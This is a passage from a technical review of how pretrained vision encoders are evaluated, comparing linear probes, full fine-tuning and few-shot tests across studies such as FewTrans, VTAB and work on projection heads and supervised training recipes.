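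| Linear probe | $4x_1+4x_2$ | 3.75 | 15 | 15 |
| Fine-tuning from a head of 0 | $5x_1+4x_2$ | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| Probe first, then fine-tuning | $4x_1+4x_2$ | 3.75 | 15 | 15 |

With very small steps, fine-tuning changes the head $v$ and the encoder's first weight $b_1$ at rates proportional to each other's size, which keeps $v^2-b_1^2$ constant. This quantity starts at $0^2-4^2=-16$, and training stops when $v\,b_1=15$, so fine-tuning ends at $v=3$ and $b_1=5$. The network is then correct on all inputs that resemble its training data, and its predictions are 20% too low on the rest. If the head starts at 3.75 instead, the error is already zero and the weights don't change.

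Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues prove a general version for inputs with many dimensions. If $L_{\text{ood}}$ is the error on data that vary in directions missing from the training set, then at every moment of fine-tuning

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}}\;\ge\;\sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\;\varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2}-\epsilon\right)$$

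- $\varphi$ measures how far the starting head is from the ideal one, and is 0 if they match.
- $\epsilon$ is the error in the pretrained features, and is 0 if they are perfect.
- $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest angle between the directions the encoder uses and those missing from the training data.
- $k$ is the number of features, $w_\star$ holds the weights of the ideal network as a whole, and $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ measures how much the new data vary in their least variable direction.

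With perfect features and a random head, the right-hand side of the bound is positive, so fine-tuning always leaves some error, while a linear probe leaves none. The bound holds throughout training, so stopping early does not help. On data like the training set, however, fine-tuning does better when the pretrained features are imperfect, because no head can fit the data exactly and fine-tuning can correct the features.

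Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues tested the predictions on real, nonlinear networks, using ten pairs of datasets in which the test images differ from the training images. They used ResNet-50s and a vision transformer pretrained with MoCo-v2, CLIP and a version of MoCo for satellite images. They compared full fine-tuning, a linear probe, and a two-step method that fits the linear head first and then fine-tunes the whole network from there.

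| | Fine-tuning | Linear probe | Probe, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images like the training images, average | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| Different test images, average of ten | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| CIFAR-10, tested on a close copy (CIFAR-10.1) | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10, tested on another dataset (STL) | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| Sketches, tested on photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |

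The linear probe beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted datasets. The exceptions were the two whose creators had tried to reproduce the original dataset. Using the shifted test data to decide when to stop fine-tuning raised its accuracy only to 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for the linear probe.

The direct evidence for distortion is more mixed. On a dataset of 17 animal categories, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The difference has the predicted sign but is small, whereas in the linear theory the features in unseen directions do not move at all. Fitting the head before fine-tuning cut both movements by a factor of nearly 20, as the theory predicts.

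On the same dataset, fine-tuning shrank the gap between two encoders. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues repeated the test with a MoCo-v1 encoder whose ImageNet accuracy was ten points lower. On the shifted images, MoCo-v2 led MoCo-v1 by about 16 points with a linear probe (82% to 66%) but by only 7 after fine-tuning (78% to 71%), because fine-tuning damaged MoCo-v2's better features and improved MoCo-v1's.

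None of the encoders tested was trained with class labels, so the results do not show whether the two-step method would reorder supervised and self-supervised encoders. They do suggest that the ranking of fine-tuned encoders depends partly on how researchers initialise the head.

### Fine-tuning with very few labels

Fine-tuning changes millions of weights, so it should overfit when labels are scarce. Kornblith and colleagues found that a linear probe can outperform fine-tuning with very few examples, but fine-tuning did better on all eleven datasets they tested once there were more than about 30 examples per class. In Newell and Deng's experiments, freezing part of the network helped with 100 to 250 labels, and full fine-tuning worked best with more.

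The effect of fine-tuning depends on the size of the network as well as the number of labels. *Masked Siamese Networks for Label-Efficient Learning* (2022) retrained the last block of masked autoencoders on small labelled subsets of ImageNet. This generally helped, but with the largest encoder, a ViT-H/14, accuracy dropped to the level of random guessing, and only linear evaluation worked. One block of that encoder has nearly 20 million weights, not far short of the number in a whole ResNet-50.

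*Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging* (Bundele, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2024) adds some indirect evidence. The researchers started ResNet-50s from supervised ImageNet weights. They trained some with labels on each medical dataset, which amounts to full fine-tuning. They trained others on the same images without labels, using eight self-supervised methods, then fitted a linear classifier on the frozen features.

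| Dataset | Labelled training images | Fine-tuned with labels | Frozen, linear classifier (range of eight methods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 546 | 85.6 | 81.7 to 89.0 |
| Retina photographs | 1,080 | 51.6 | 46.2 to 54.1 |
| Chest X-rays, pneumonia | 4,708 | 89.4 | 92.2 to 95.4 |
| Skin lesions | 7,007 | 82.8 | 76.7 to 79.3 |
| Kidney cells | 165,466 | 71.7 | 55.2 to 60.6 |

Fine-tuning beat all eight frozen encoders on the two larger datasets. It lost to all eight on the pneumonia X-rays and to six of them on breast ultrasound. Overfitting during fine-tuning would produce roughly this pattern, but only one frozen encoder beat fine-tuning on the retina photographs, and scores on the two smallest datasets vary by several points from run to run. The frozen encoders had also had extra self-supervised training on the medical images, which may explain their lead.

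Bundele and colleagues also cut the labels to 1%, but in that test they fitted only linear classifiers. For the five methods whose losses they tabulate, accuracy fell by 5 to 7 points on average with a ResNet-50 and by 7 to 9 with a small vision transformer, when both encoders started from random weights. This shows that frozen features can still work well with very few labels, but it doesn't show that fine-tuned ones would have done worse.

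In other few-shot results, fine-tuning does better than a linear classifier. In the 2026 benchmark by Luo, Zhang and colleagues, one encoder scored 77.2% with a linear classifier and 81.0% after full fine-tuning, with at most ten labelled images per class. The benchmark's tasks have few classes, which probably makes fine-tuning easier than it is on ImageNet, with its thousand classes.

The reversals in this section mostly involve masked models, whose features work poorly with a linear probe. None of the 2021 encoders is a masked model, and in the five-shot tests of Luo, Wu and colleagues, the ranking of ResNet-50s barely depended on the adaptation method.

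## How much the supervised baseline's recipe matters

In most of the comparisons so far, "supervised" means the ResNet-50 that comes with the PyTorch library. It was trained for about 100 passes over ImageNet, with little augmentation beyond random cropping and flipping. The self-supervised models typically trained for 200 to 1,000 passes with stronger augmentation, and most used a projection head, a small extra network that researchers discard after pretraining. Any of these differences could change how well features transfer, whether or not training uses labels.

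### A supervised network with SimCLR's training

In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, which introduced SimCLR, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) trained their supervised baseline much as they trained SimCLR. They trained ResNet-50s on the ImageNet labels for 1,000 epochs, with SimCLR's crops, colour distortion and blur but no projection head. They then ran linear evaluation and full fine-tuning on the twelve datasets from Kornblith, Shlens and Le's study. The table gives averages across the datasets and the number each method won.

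| Network and test | SimCLR | Supervised | SimCLR wins | Supervised wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, linear | 70.6 | 77.2 | 0 | 12 |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 85.5 | 86.1 | 3 | 9 |
| ResNet-50 four times as wide, linear | 77.4 | 79.1 | 5 | 7 |
| ResNet-50 four times as wide, fine-tuned | 87.6 | 87.6 | 7 | 5 |

With the standard ResNet-50, the supervised network won every linear test, though on DTD by only 0.4 points. Chen and colleagues write that it won on ten datasets after fine-tuning, but by their reported scores it won on nine. Widening the networks helped SimCLR more than it helped the supervised network. After fine-tuning, many of the differences between the wide networks were small. By a significance test, SimCLR was better on five datasets, the supervised network was better on two (Pets and Flowers), and the other five were ties.

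Chen and colleagues' supervised baseline scored 66.7% on Cars and 61.0% on Aircraft, far above the 44.9% and 43.6% that Ericsson and colleagues measured for the standard checkpoint under nearly the same linear protocol. DeepCluster-v2, which ranked first in the 2021 linear test, scored 58.6% and 54.5%.

Small differences in the test procedure could account for some of this gap. SimCLR provides a rough check because both studies tested it. On the ten datasets that both studies share with the few-shot test, SimCLR averaged 73.0% in Chen and colleagues' study and 71.8% in Ericsson and colleagues', while the supervised networks averaged 78.9% and 72.8%. The test procedure therefore seems to account for about one point of the supervised gap and the training recipe for about five. With five more points, the supervised encoder would have roughly matched DeepCluster-v2 (78.4%) and SwAV (77.4%) in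 2021 instead of ranking fifth. Chen and colleagues ran no few-shot episodes, so it is unknown whether this recipe would also have changed the supervised lead in that test.

### Longer training and heavier alterations

Chen and colleagues' supervised ResNet-50 reached 76.5% on ImageNet after 90 passes with cropping alone, and 76.4% after 1,000 passes with colour distortion and blur. They found that the second recipe did much better in linear evaluation on some of the transfer datasets, but researchers who tune a supervised network for ImageNet accuracy would have no reason to prefer it.

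Other studies found smaller gains from the same changes. In *No Reason for No Supervision*, Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues (2022) trained supervised ResNet-50s for 100 epochs and averaged the log-odds of their linear-evaluation accuracy over 13 datasets. A rise of 0.1 in log-odds takes an accuracy of 75% to about 77%. The networks scored 1.07 with PyTorch's standard augmentations and 1.08 with DINO's. With DINO's augmentations and 800 epochs, the score was 1.13. Islam and colleagues' cross-entropy network also stayed about four points behind MoCo-v2 in linear evaluation when trained with MoCo's augmentations.

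The results may differ because the gains are concentrated in a few datasets. The supervised ResNet-50 in Nayman and colleagues' study had a modern recipe and 78.7% accuracy on ImageNet. It scored 67.4% on Cars, as high as Chen and colleagues' baseline, but only 46.4% on Aircraft. Cars and Aircraft also had the largest swings in the 2021 comparison.

### How a projection head works

SimCLR's projection head sits between the encoder and the loss.

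1. The encoder turns an altered image into 2,048 features, $h$.
2. The head multiplies $h$ by a matrix, sets the negative results to zero (an operation called ReLU) and multiplies by a second matrix, which leaves 128 numbers, $z=W_2\max(0,W_1h)$.
3. The contrastive loss compares the $z$ of different images and copies, and training adjusts both the head and the encoder.
4. After pretraining, researchers discard the head and give $h$ to the downstream classifier.

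The loss pushes the network to give the two altered copies of an image the same $z$. Since the copies differ in colour, $z$ has to discard colour information, but $h$ can keep it because the head can remove it afterwards.

Suppose $h$ is a single number and the head computes $z=\max(0,h)+\max(0,-h)$, which is the absolute value of $h$. If photographs of red convertibles have $h=3$ and those of blue ones have $h=-3$, every convertible gets $z=3$, but $h$ still separates the two colours. Without the head, the loss would act on $h$ directly and push the two values together.

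The gradient shows the same thing. Let $D$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every hidden unit that is above zero for a given image and a 0 for the others. The encoder's features then receive

$$\nabla_h\mathcal{L}=W_1^\top D\,W_2^\top\,\nabla_z\mathcal{L}$$

In ordinary supervised training, cross-entropy pulls the features of all images in a class towards one weight vector. With a head, $D$ differs from image to image, so the features of two images in the same class can move in different directions.

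Chen and colleagues measured what the projection head discards by training small networks to predict how an image had been altered, using either the head's input $h$ or its output $z$. The networks identified rotations correctly 67.6% of the time from $h$ and 25.6% from $z$, where chance is 25%. They told noisy images from clean ones 99.5% of the time from $h$ and 59.6% from $z$, where chance is 50%. On ImageNet, a linear classifier scored more than ten points higher on $h$ than on $z$. It also scored more than ten points higher when the model had been trained with a nonlinear head than with no head.

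### Adding a head to supervised training

A head can be placed in front of a supervised network's final layer in the same way. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Transferability of Supervised Pretraining*, split ImageNet into 652 classes for pretraining, mostly living things, and 348 classes of man-made objects for testing. They then fitted classifiers on the output of each stage of the network. Supervised features were better than those of BYOL and MoCo through the fourth stage. At the fifth and last stage, the supervised features got worse, while those of BYOL and MoCo-v2, which have a head after that stage, kept improving.

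| ResNet-50, 300 passes | Accuracy on the new classes, no head | With a head |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised cross-entropy | 54.4 | 64.1 |
| BYOL | 39.0 | 62.3 |
| MoCo-v1 | 54.1 | 59.2 |

The supervised network with a head beat BYOL, and longer training helped it. Without a head, the network transferred worse after 300 passes over the training data than after 100 (55.9%).

Wang and colleagues also tested parts of the head separately. With 100 passes, a head with 2,048 output numbers raised accuracy on the new classes from 55.9% to 62.5%. A single linear layer gave only 56.6%, but two linear layers with batch normalisation between them, which rescales each number to a standard spread, reached 61.0% without any ReLU. The absolute-value example therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the head must also change how training proceeds.

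They then pretrained on all of ImageNet and tested on the twelve datasets that Islam and colleagues had used, most of them distant from ImageNet. The MoCo-v2 scores come from that earlier study.

| Pretraining | Linear | Fine-tuned on 1,000 images | 5-way 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 75.9 | 70.5 | 67.8 |
| Cross-entropy with head | 81.7 | 71.7 | 71.7 |
| Supervised contrastive without head | 67.1 | 70.1 | 59.2 |
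| Supervised contrastive | 80.8 | 71.2 | 71.6 |
| MoCo-v2 | 79.7 | 70.9 | not reported |

In linear evaluation, the head moved cross-entropy from 3.8 points behind MoCo-v2 to 2.0 points ahead. It also added 4.0 points in the few-shot test. Differences after fine-tuning were again small.

Islam and colleagues compared a cross-entropy network without a head to contrastive networks with one, and credited the contrastive loss for the better transfer. The table also casts doubt on that explanation. Without its head, the supervised contrastive network did worse than plain cross-entropy on all three tests, and when both had heads, cross-entropy did slightly better.

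### The price on ImageNet

Sariyildiz and colleagues varied the depth of the head and added multi-crop, a technique from SwAV that adds several small, low-resolution crops of each image. Most of their networks use cosine softmax, the loss that produced high class separation and poor transfer in Kornblith and colleagues' experiments. The transfer column again shows the average log-odds over the same 13 datasets.

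| Training | ImageNet | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 76.4 | 1.08 |
| Ordinary softmax, multi-crop | 78.9 | 1.23 |
| Cosine softmax | 76.6 | 0.10 |
| Cosine softmax, multi-crop | 79.7 | 0.25 |
| The same with a head of one hidden layer | 79.8 | 1.15 |
| The same with two hidden layers | 78.6 | 1.31 |
| The same with three hidden layers | 77.5 | 1.33 |
| DINO, no labels | 74.8 | 1.26 |

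A deeper head improves transfer, but beyond one layer it lowers ImageNet accuracy. The jump from 0.25 to 1.15 makes the head look more effective than it is, because cosine softmax without a head performs unusually badly. Ordinary softmax with multi-crop and no head already reaches 1.23, and models with two or three hidden layers in the head score about 0.1 higher.

Their best network for transfer, t-ReX, has a three-layer head and replaces the final layer's learned weights with running class averages, so training resembles a nearest-centroid rule. It scored 1.36. It beat DINO on ten of the 13 datasets, tied on DTD and lost narrowly on two. On Cars it reached 74.2% against DINO's 67.4%, and on Aircraft 67.3% against 62.5%.

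On L4, the fourth distance level of ImageNet-CoG, the ordinary supervised ResNet-50 trailed DINO by 4.5 points with all the labels, while t-ReX led DINO by 0.8. DINO trained for 800 passes over the data and t-ReX for 100, though each t-ReX pass used nine crops per image. Sariyildiz and colleagues trained each configuration only once. They tested only linear classifiers, so they did not show how t-ReX would rank with few labels.

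Their measurements only partly support the idea that compact classes hurt transfer. Adding a head increased the distance between images of the same ImageNet class, as that idea predicts, but within-class distance on the transfer datasets was not strongly related to accuracy. Sparsity, the share of features close to zero, predicted accuracy better, and the head greatly reduced it. Cross-entropy applied directly to the features pushes them towards having few active values, and a head lets the encoder avoid that.

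### Mixing labels with self-supervision

Self-supervised methods can also use labels, as the exemplar loss of Zhao and colleagues does. Nayman and colleagues compared several methods that combine labels with self-supervision against a strong supervised baseline on 14 datasets. Their transfer score is an average log-odds relative to the other networks in the comparison. Scores are multiplied by 100 here where necessary so that both columns use the same scale.

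| ResNet-50 | Linear | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 7.3 | 1.2 |
| Supervised contrastive | 12.6 | 0.7 |
| Cross-entropy + self-supervised loss | −3.9 | 0.3 |
| SwAV | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| DINO | 8.1 | −2.4 |
| DINO, then slow training on labels | 22.6 | 12.6 |

Islam and colleagues gained 4.5 points in linear evaluation by adding a self-supervised loss to cross-entropy, but here the combination did worse than supervised training alone. Either the stronger baseline or the choice of datasets, which were mostly everyday objects instead of distant domains, could explain the change. The supervised network was just behind DINO in linear evaluation and ahead of it after fine-tuning. The best network in both evaluations was trained first with DINO and then on labels, with one encoder update for every four classifier updates.

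Oh and Lee added labels to BYOL. Their version, SupBYOL, keeps BYOL's own loss and adds one that trains the features to predict the average stored features of other images from the same class:

$$\ell=\alpha\,\ell_{\text{self}}+(1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{sup}}$$

They pretrained ResNet-50s on 100 ImageNet classes and used $\alpha=0.5$ for the main tests. In a similar method without the slow-moving second network, lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.5 cut the share of feature variance that lies within classes from 75% to 11%. Linear accuracy on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, rose from 36.1% to 43.5%, then fell to 41.5% at $\alpha=0$.

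The linear and few-shot tests use mostly different datasets, but three appear in both. The few-shot scores are averages over 2,000 episodes, each with a newly fitted linear classifier.

| Dataset | Test | BYOL | Supervised contrastive | SupBYOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | linear | 37.1 | 35.8 | 43.2 |
| | 5-way 5-shot | 61.0 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Flowers | linear | 88.1 | 89.1 | 91.1 |
| | 5-way 5-shot | 90.4 | 92.8 | 92.8 |
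| DTD | linear | 67.5 | 65.2 | 67.4 |
| | 5-way 5-shot | 77.6 | 75.6 | 77.6 |

On CUB, BYOL leads the supervised contrastive network by 1.3 points in linear evaluation but trails it by 4.0 in the few-shot test. Both networks were trained with a projection head and the same augmentations, so the protocols can disagree even when the recipes are close. On the other two datasets, the two networks rank in the same order in both tests. SupBYOL does no better than BYOL on textures in either test, which fits the earlier evidence that object labels help little with learning textures.

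### Self-supervised encoders differ among themselves

The choice of self-supervised method matters as much as the choice of supervised baseline. In *Beyond Supervised vs. Unsupervised*, Gwilliam and Shrivastava (2022) object to studies that use one method, usually MoCo or SimCLR, to represent the whole field. They tested six self-supervised ResNet-50s and a supervised one on ImageNet and six fine-grained datasets, using both a linear classifier and k-nearest neighbours. The self-supervised models include Barlow Twins, which makes the features of two altered copies of an image agree while keeping different features uncorrelated, and SimSiam, a simplified relative of BYOL.

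| Encoder | Cars, linear | Cars, neighbours | Aircraft, linear | Aircraft, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 57.7 | 30.2 | 48.1 | 31.6 |
| DeepCluster-v2 | 67.8 | 25.5 | 58.4 | 32.7 |
| Barlow Twins | 65.3 | 26.9 | 58.5 | 31.8 |
| SwAV | 62.0 | 20.8 | 55.7 | 28.8 |
| SimSiam | 53.3 | 18.4 | 52.2 | 27.4 |
| MoCo-v2 | 49.7 | 14.6 | 49.9 | 21.4 |
| SimCLR | 45.0 | 14.7 | 44.4 | 21.2 |

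In linear evaluation on Cars, the self-supervised encoders' scores span 22.8 points. The supervised baseline beats SimCLR by 12.7 points but trails DeepCluster-v2 by 10.0, so whether labels appear to help or hurt depends on which self-supervised encoder is used for comparison. Training time does not explain the low score of SimCLR, which stayed between 44.6% and 46.4% with both 100 and 1,000 passes over the training data.

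The table also gives evidence about the cause of the 2021 reversal. Both classifiers used all the training labels and chose among all 196 car models, yet the supervised encoder went from fourth under the linear classifier to first under k-nearest neighbours. On Aircraft it went from sixth to third. On CUB, where it led both times, its margin over the best self-supervised encoder grew from 0.7 to 22.2 points. Supervised features therefore do relatively better under a classifier that relies on raw distances, even with plentiful labels. The linear protocol also included batch normalisation, which evens out the spread of the features, so rescaling may explain part of the change.

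Gwilliam and Shrivastava also compared the encoders' features layer by layer. The features were fairly similar until the last block, where they diverged. DeepCluster's final features were closer to the supervised network's than MoCo's were to Barlow Twins'. DeepCluster trains with cross-entropy on its own cluster assignments, so the loss seems to shape the final features at least as much as the source of the labels does.

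### Captions against images alone

Comparisons of large encoders are now usually between those trained on images with captions, such as CLIP and SigLIP 2, and those trained on images alone, such as DINOv2 and DINOv3. The recipe problem is worse here, because the two groups often differ in their pretraining images as well as in size, loss and training length. Web-SSL, a family of image-only encoders from 2025, removes the difference in images by training on the kind of web images that caption-trained encoders use.

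The protocols can disagree about these encoders too, and in the opposite direction from 2021. Among the encoders Dubois and colleagues evaluated, CLIP was the most accurate on ImageNet with all the labels, but with three labels per class it fell behind MSN, which learned from images alone. MSN was pretrained on ImageNet images, which probably helped it there. In the 2026 benchmark of Luo, Zhang and colleagues, CLIP and DINOv2 performed about equally well after full fine-tuning on a few labelled textures.

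## What this means for benchmarking representations

Researchers usually publish one or two scores per encoder, and readers use them to predict performance on tasks that nobody has tested. One large study found that linear scores on ImageNet predict rankings on other tasks fairly well. Another large study found that linear evaluation and fine-tuning lead to different conclusions.

### How well ImageNet scores predict other rankings

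Marks and colleagues collected 26 self-supervised encoders, all ResNet-50s or ViT-B/16s pretrained on ImageNet. They scored each one on ImageNet with k-nearest neighbours, a linear probe, and fine-tuning of the whole network on 100%, 10% or 1% of the labels. They also scored each encoder on eleven other datasets with k-nearest neighbours, a linear probe and full fine-tuning. They used the same standard training settings for every encoder.

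They compared the resulting rankings with Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between encoder $i$'s ranks in two tests of $n$ encoders, then

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A value of 1 means the two tests give the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

The linear score on ImageNet was the best predictor on average across the other datasets and tests, at 0.85, followed by k-nearest neighbours at 0.84. Fine-tuning on 10% of the ImageNet labels best predicted fine-tuned accuracy on the other datasets. Fine-tuning on all of the labels was a worse predictor than the probes, which take much less compute. Marks and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the other datasets are small, so fine-tuning on them takes about as few training steps as fine-tuning on a fraction of ImageNet.

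The predictions were better when the new dataset had new classes than when it had ImageNet's classes in another visual style. They also covered only the encoders' ranking. On some datasets, encoders with almost the same fine-tuned accuracy on ImageNet differed considerably in accuracy after fine-tuning on the new data.

Even with a rank correlation of 0.85, the two tests would rank about one pair of encoders in six in opposite orders, assuming the scores are normally distributed. The linear score is therefore less helpful for choosing between two particular encoders than the correlation suggests.

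The 26 encoders also included none trained on labels, and the tests included no few-shot episodes. In the 2021 comparison by Ericsson and colleagues, the linear and few-shot rankings of the seven leading encoders have a rank correlation of 0.54. Without the supervised encoder, the correlation among the other six is 0.83. Protocols can therefore mostly agree in a study of self-supervised encoders alone, even if they disagree much more about how those encoders compare with supervised ones.

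### Where linear evaluation gives a different answer

Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues (2019) judged linear evaluation less favourably in *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark*. Their benchmark, VTAB, has 19 tasks with 1,000 labelled images each. Seven tasks use ordinary photographs, four use satellite or medical images, and eight test understanding of a scene's structure, such as how many objects it contains or how far away the nearest one is. They compared 18 methods, mostly on ResNet-50s, including supervised, self-supervised and generative pretraining, as well as training from random weights.

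The supervised encoder averaged 65.6% after fine-tuning and 57.3% with a linear classifier. Some conclusions changed as well as the scores:

- The discriminator of a generative network (the part that learns to tell real images from generated ones) scored 43.3% with a linear classifier, ahead of two self-supervised methods that learn from image patches. After fine-tuning, both of those methods clearly beat it.
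- Two encoders trained with 10% of the ImageNet labels plus self-supervision trailed the fully supervised one by 4 to 5 points in linear evaluation, but by only 1 to 2 points after fine-tuning.

Marks and colleagues asked whether a linear score on ImageNet predicts a ranking averaged over three tests, two of which also freeze the encoder. Zhai and colleagues asked whether linear and fine-tuned scores agree on the same task. The two scores often agreed poorly on the satellite, medical and scene-structure tasks, which are unlike the object and species datasets that make up much of the study by Marks and colleagues. Zhai and colleagues also compared more varied methods on their benchmark, VTAB, and used far fewer labels. The studies partly agree about fine-tuning, since neither found linear evaluation to be the best predictor of fine-tuned performance.

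Architecture complicates these comparisons. DINO and MoCo-v3 both have ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 versions, and for both, Marks and colleagues found that the transformer did better after fine-tuning than its linear score would suggest. They conclude that architecture causes the gap between the two scores more than the kind of pretraining does. Architecture can't be the whole explanation, because the five ViT-B/16 encoders compared earlier share an architecture and still differ far more in their linear scores than in their fine-tuned ones.

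Many encoders now supply the visual input to a language model that answers questions about images. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) finds that encoders' linear evaluation scores only partly explain how well they perform in this role.

### How much a few-shot score depends on luck

Few-shot scores can also depend on which few images are labelled. Luo, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one encoder, a small DINOv2, on tasks from the EuroSAT satellite dataset with one labelled image per class. The 95% interval for a single task ran from under 50% to over 80%. The encoder and training method were the same, so the choice of images alone could decide which of two encoders looked better. Earlier papers often averaged over one to three such tasks and gave no error bars.

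The FewTrans benchmark draws 600 tasks from each of ten datasets. The small DINOv2 model scores 87.0 ± 0.9 on the EuroSAT tasks, which have up to ten labeled images per class. With the same spread across tasks, sampling only three would have given an uncertainty of about ±13 points.

Testing every encoder on the same tasks makes comparisons more precise, because a hard task lowers all the scores together. Suppose two encoders' scores each have a standard deviation of 11 points across tasks, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. Over 600 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between their averages is about ±0.6 points if the encoders are tested on the same tasks and ±1.2 if they are tested on different ones. FewTrans uses the same tasks throughout, and its paired comparison of two fine-tuning methods over 6,000 tasks could detect a difference of 0.85 points, although six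 of the ten datasets showed no significant difference individually.

### Tuning without a validation set

Fine-tuning also requires choosing settings, such as the number of passes over the data and the learning rates. Researchers often choose them using a large labelled validation set, which a real user with five labelled images per class would not have. Luo, Zhang and colleagues call this the "validation set illusion".

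Few-shot accuracy depends heavily on the training settings. In ten one-shot tasks from EuroSAT, the best number of training passes ranged from 15 to 40, and the best learning rate varied 25-fold for the encoder and 20-fold for the classifier. On a single task, different settings gave accuracies from around 20% to more than 60%. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the labelled set for testing, helps little here. With one label per class there is nothing to hold out, and with five, five-fold cross-validation trains on only four at a time, so it finds the best settings for a four-label task.

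FewTrans avoids the choice by training with every combination of settings in a small grid and averaging the scores of the resulting classifiers. If $g_i(x)$ is the list of class scores that setting $i$ gives to image $x$, the prediction is the class with the highest value in

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i(x)$$

The researchers find the centre of the grid on a separate dataset, so the method uses no extra labels from the task. The table compares the method's results with those of nine individual settings, averaged over 50 one-shot tasks.

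| | Worst setting | Average setting | Best setting | Averaged classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 42.5 | 60.0 | 71.0 | 70.2 |
| Aircraft | 60.5 | 61.4 | 61.9 | 63.4 |

On EuroSAT, averaging comes within a point of the best setting, which a user could identify only with test labels. On Aircraft, it beats every individual setting.

Because the average uses raw scores, one bad setting that produces large scores can outweigh several good ones. For example, if two settings give the right class scores of 2 and 1.5 and the wrong class 1 and 1.2, a third setting that gives the right class 0 and the wrong class 6 would make the average favour the wrong class. Luo, Zhang and colleagues argue that this is fair because it penalises methods that are sensitive to their settings. The evidence for that is modest. The correlation between a method's sensitivity and its penalty was 0.38, so sensitivity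 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the penalty.

VTAB instead counts any images used for tuning towards the 1,000 labels. Either approach is more realistic than using a separate validation set. The nearest-centroid classifier needs no validation images.

### The FewTrans standings

The table shows the average over all ten datasets and the scores on three of them, after full fine-tuning.

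| Encoder | Pretraining | Images | Average | Aircraft | Fungi | EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | labels | 1.3 million | 68.9 | 51.7 | 47.6 | 84.1 |
| MAE, ViT-B | no labels | 1.3 million | 77.4 | 52.3 | 62.1 | 88.1 |
| Swin-B | labels | 1.3 million | 77.6 | 55.4 | 60.7 | 87.6 |
| EsViT, Swin-B | no labels | 1.3 million | 77.7 | 57.7 | 62.9 | 87.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | labels | 1.3 million | 77.9 | 55.7 | 60.8 | 86.4 |
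| iBOT, ViT-B | no labels | 1.3 million | 78.0 | 56.7 | 60.8 | 89.1 |
| BiT, ResNet-101 | labels | 14 million | 79.5 | 57.5 | 67.9 | 87.0 |
| CLIP, ViT-B | captions | 400 million | 82.7 | 78.8 | 54.8 | 88.5 |
| DINOv2, ViT-S | no labels | 142 million | 82.8 | 67.3 | 69.9 | 87.0 |
| DINOv2, ViT-B | no labels | 142 million | 85.3 | 70.3 | 74.9 | 87.7 |

The five modern encoders pretrained on the standard ImageNet set have nearly the same average scores. The published interval of ±1.1 points for these averages is about as wide as the interval for a single dataset, but an average over ten datasets should vary less, by roughly ±0.35 points. The 0.6-point gap between MAE and iBOT may therefore be real on these ten datasets, but it is too small to matter to most users, and a different choice of datasets could reverse it.

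The larger gaps are harder to attribute. ResNet-50 has an older architecture and an older training recipe than the other five ImageNet encoders, and either could explain its deficit. The small DINOv2 beats all five despite being a much smaller network, probably because it was pretrained on 142 million images, though its training method also differs.

Encoders with similar averages can perform very differently on individual datasets. CLIP and the small DINOv2 have almost the same average, but CLIP leads by 11.5 points on Aircraft and trails by 15.1 on Fungi. Luo, Zhang and colleagues attribute CLIP's weakness on Fungi to its text encoder, which was rarely trained on the species' Latin names. The ViT-B version of DINOv2 has the best average but trails iBOT by 1.4 points on EuroSAT, so its extra pretraining images seem to have given it no advantage on satellite photographs.

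The choice of datasets also affects the result. Luo, Zhang and colleagues removed Pets, Food-101 and Caltech-101 from more than 40 candidates because modern encoders score too highly on them for differences between the encoders to show. This makes the benchmark more sensitive but less representative of the easy tasks that many users have.

### Comparing with an encoder that never trained

A ranking of pretrained encoders always has a top entry, even if pretraining helped none of them, so two baselines are useful for checking whether it did. The first is a classifier trained on the features of a frozen encoder with random weights, which shows what the architecture provides by itself. The second is training from scratch, which is the fair comparison for fine-tuning.

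Major, Razmadze and Shavit (2026), in *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?*, applied both baselines to series of measurements over time instead of images. They pretrained the same transformer with seven self-supervised methods, and defined the gain from pretraining as

$$\Delta=s\,\big[M(\theta_{\text{pretrained}})-M(\theta_{\text{baseline}})\big]$$

where $M$ is the score on the downstream task, and $s$ is +1 if higher scores are better and −1 if lower ones are. The table shows how often the gain was positive, counting each method on each dataset as one comparison.

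| Task | Linear probe, against a random frozen encoder | Fine-tuning, against training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting future values (squared error) | 9 of 49 | 3 of 35 |
| Classifying series (accuracy) | 29 of 63 | 42 of 63 |
| Detecting anomalous events (event-wise F1) | 33 of 35 | 24 of 35 |

Pretraining helped with anomaly detection but usually hurt forecasting. LeJEPA had the highest linear accuracy on five of the nine classification datasets, but led on only two after fine-tuning. It did worse than the random encoder on every forecasting dataset. Major and colleagues suggest that its training separates classes well but discards the smooth numerical detail that forecasting needs.

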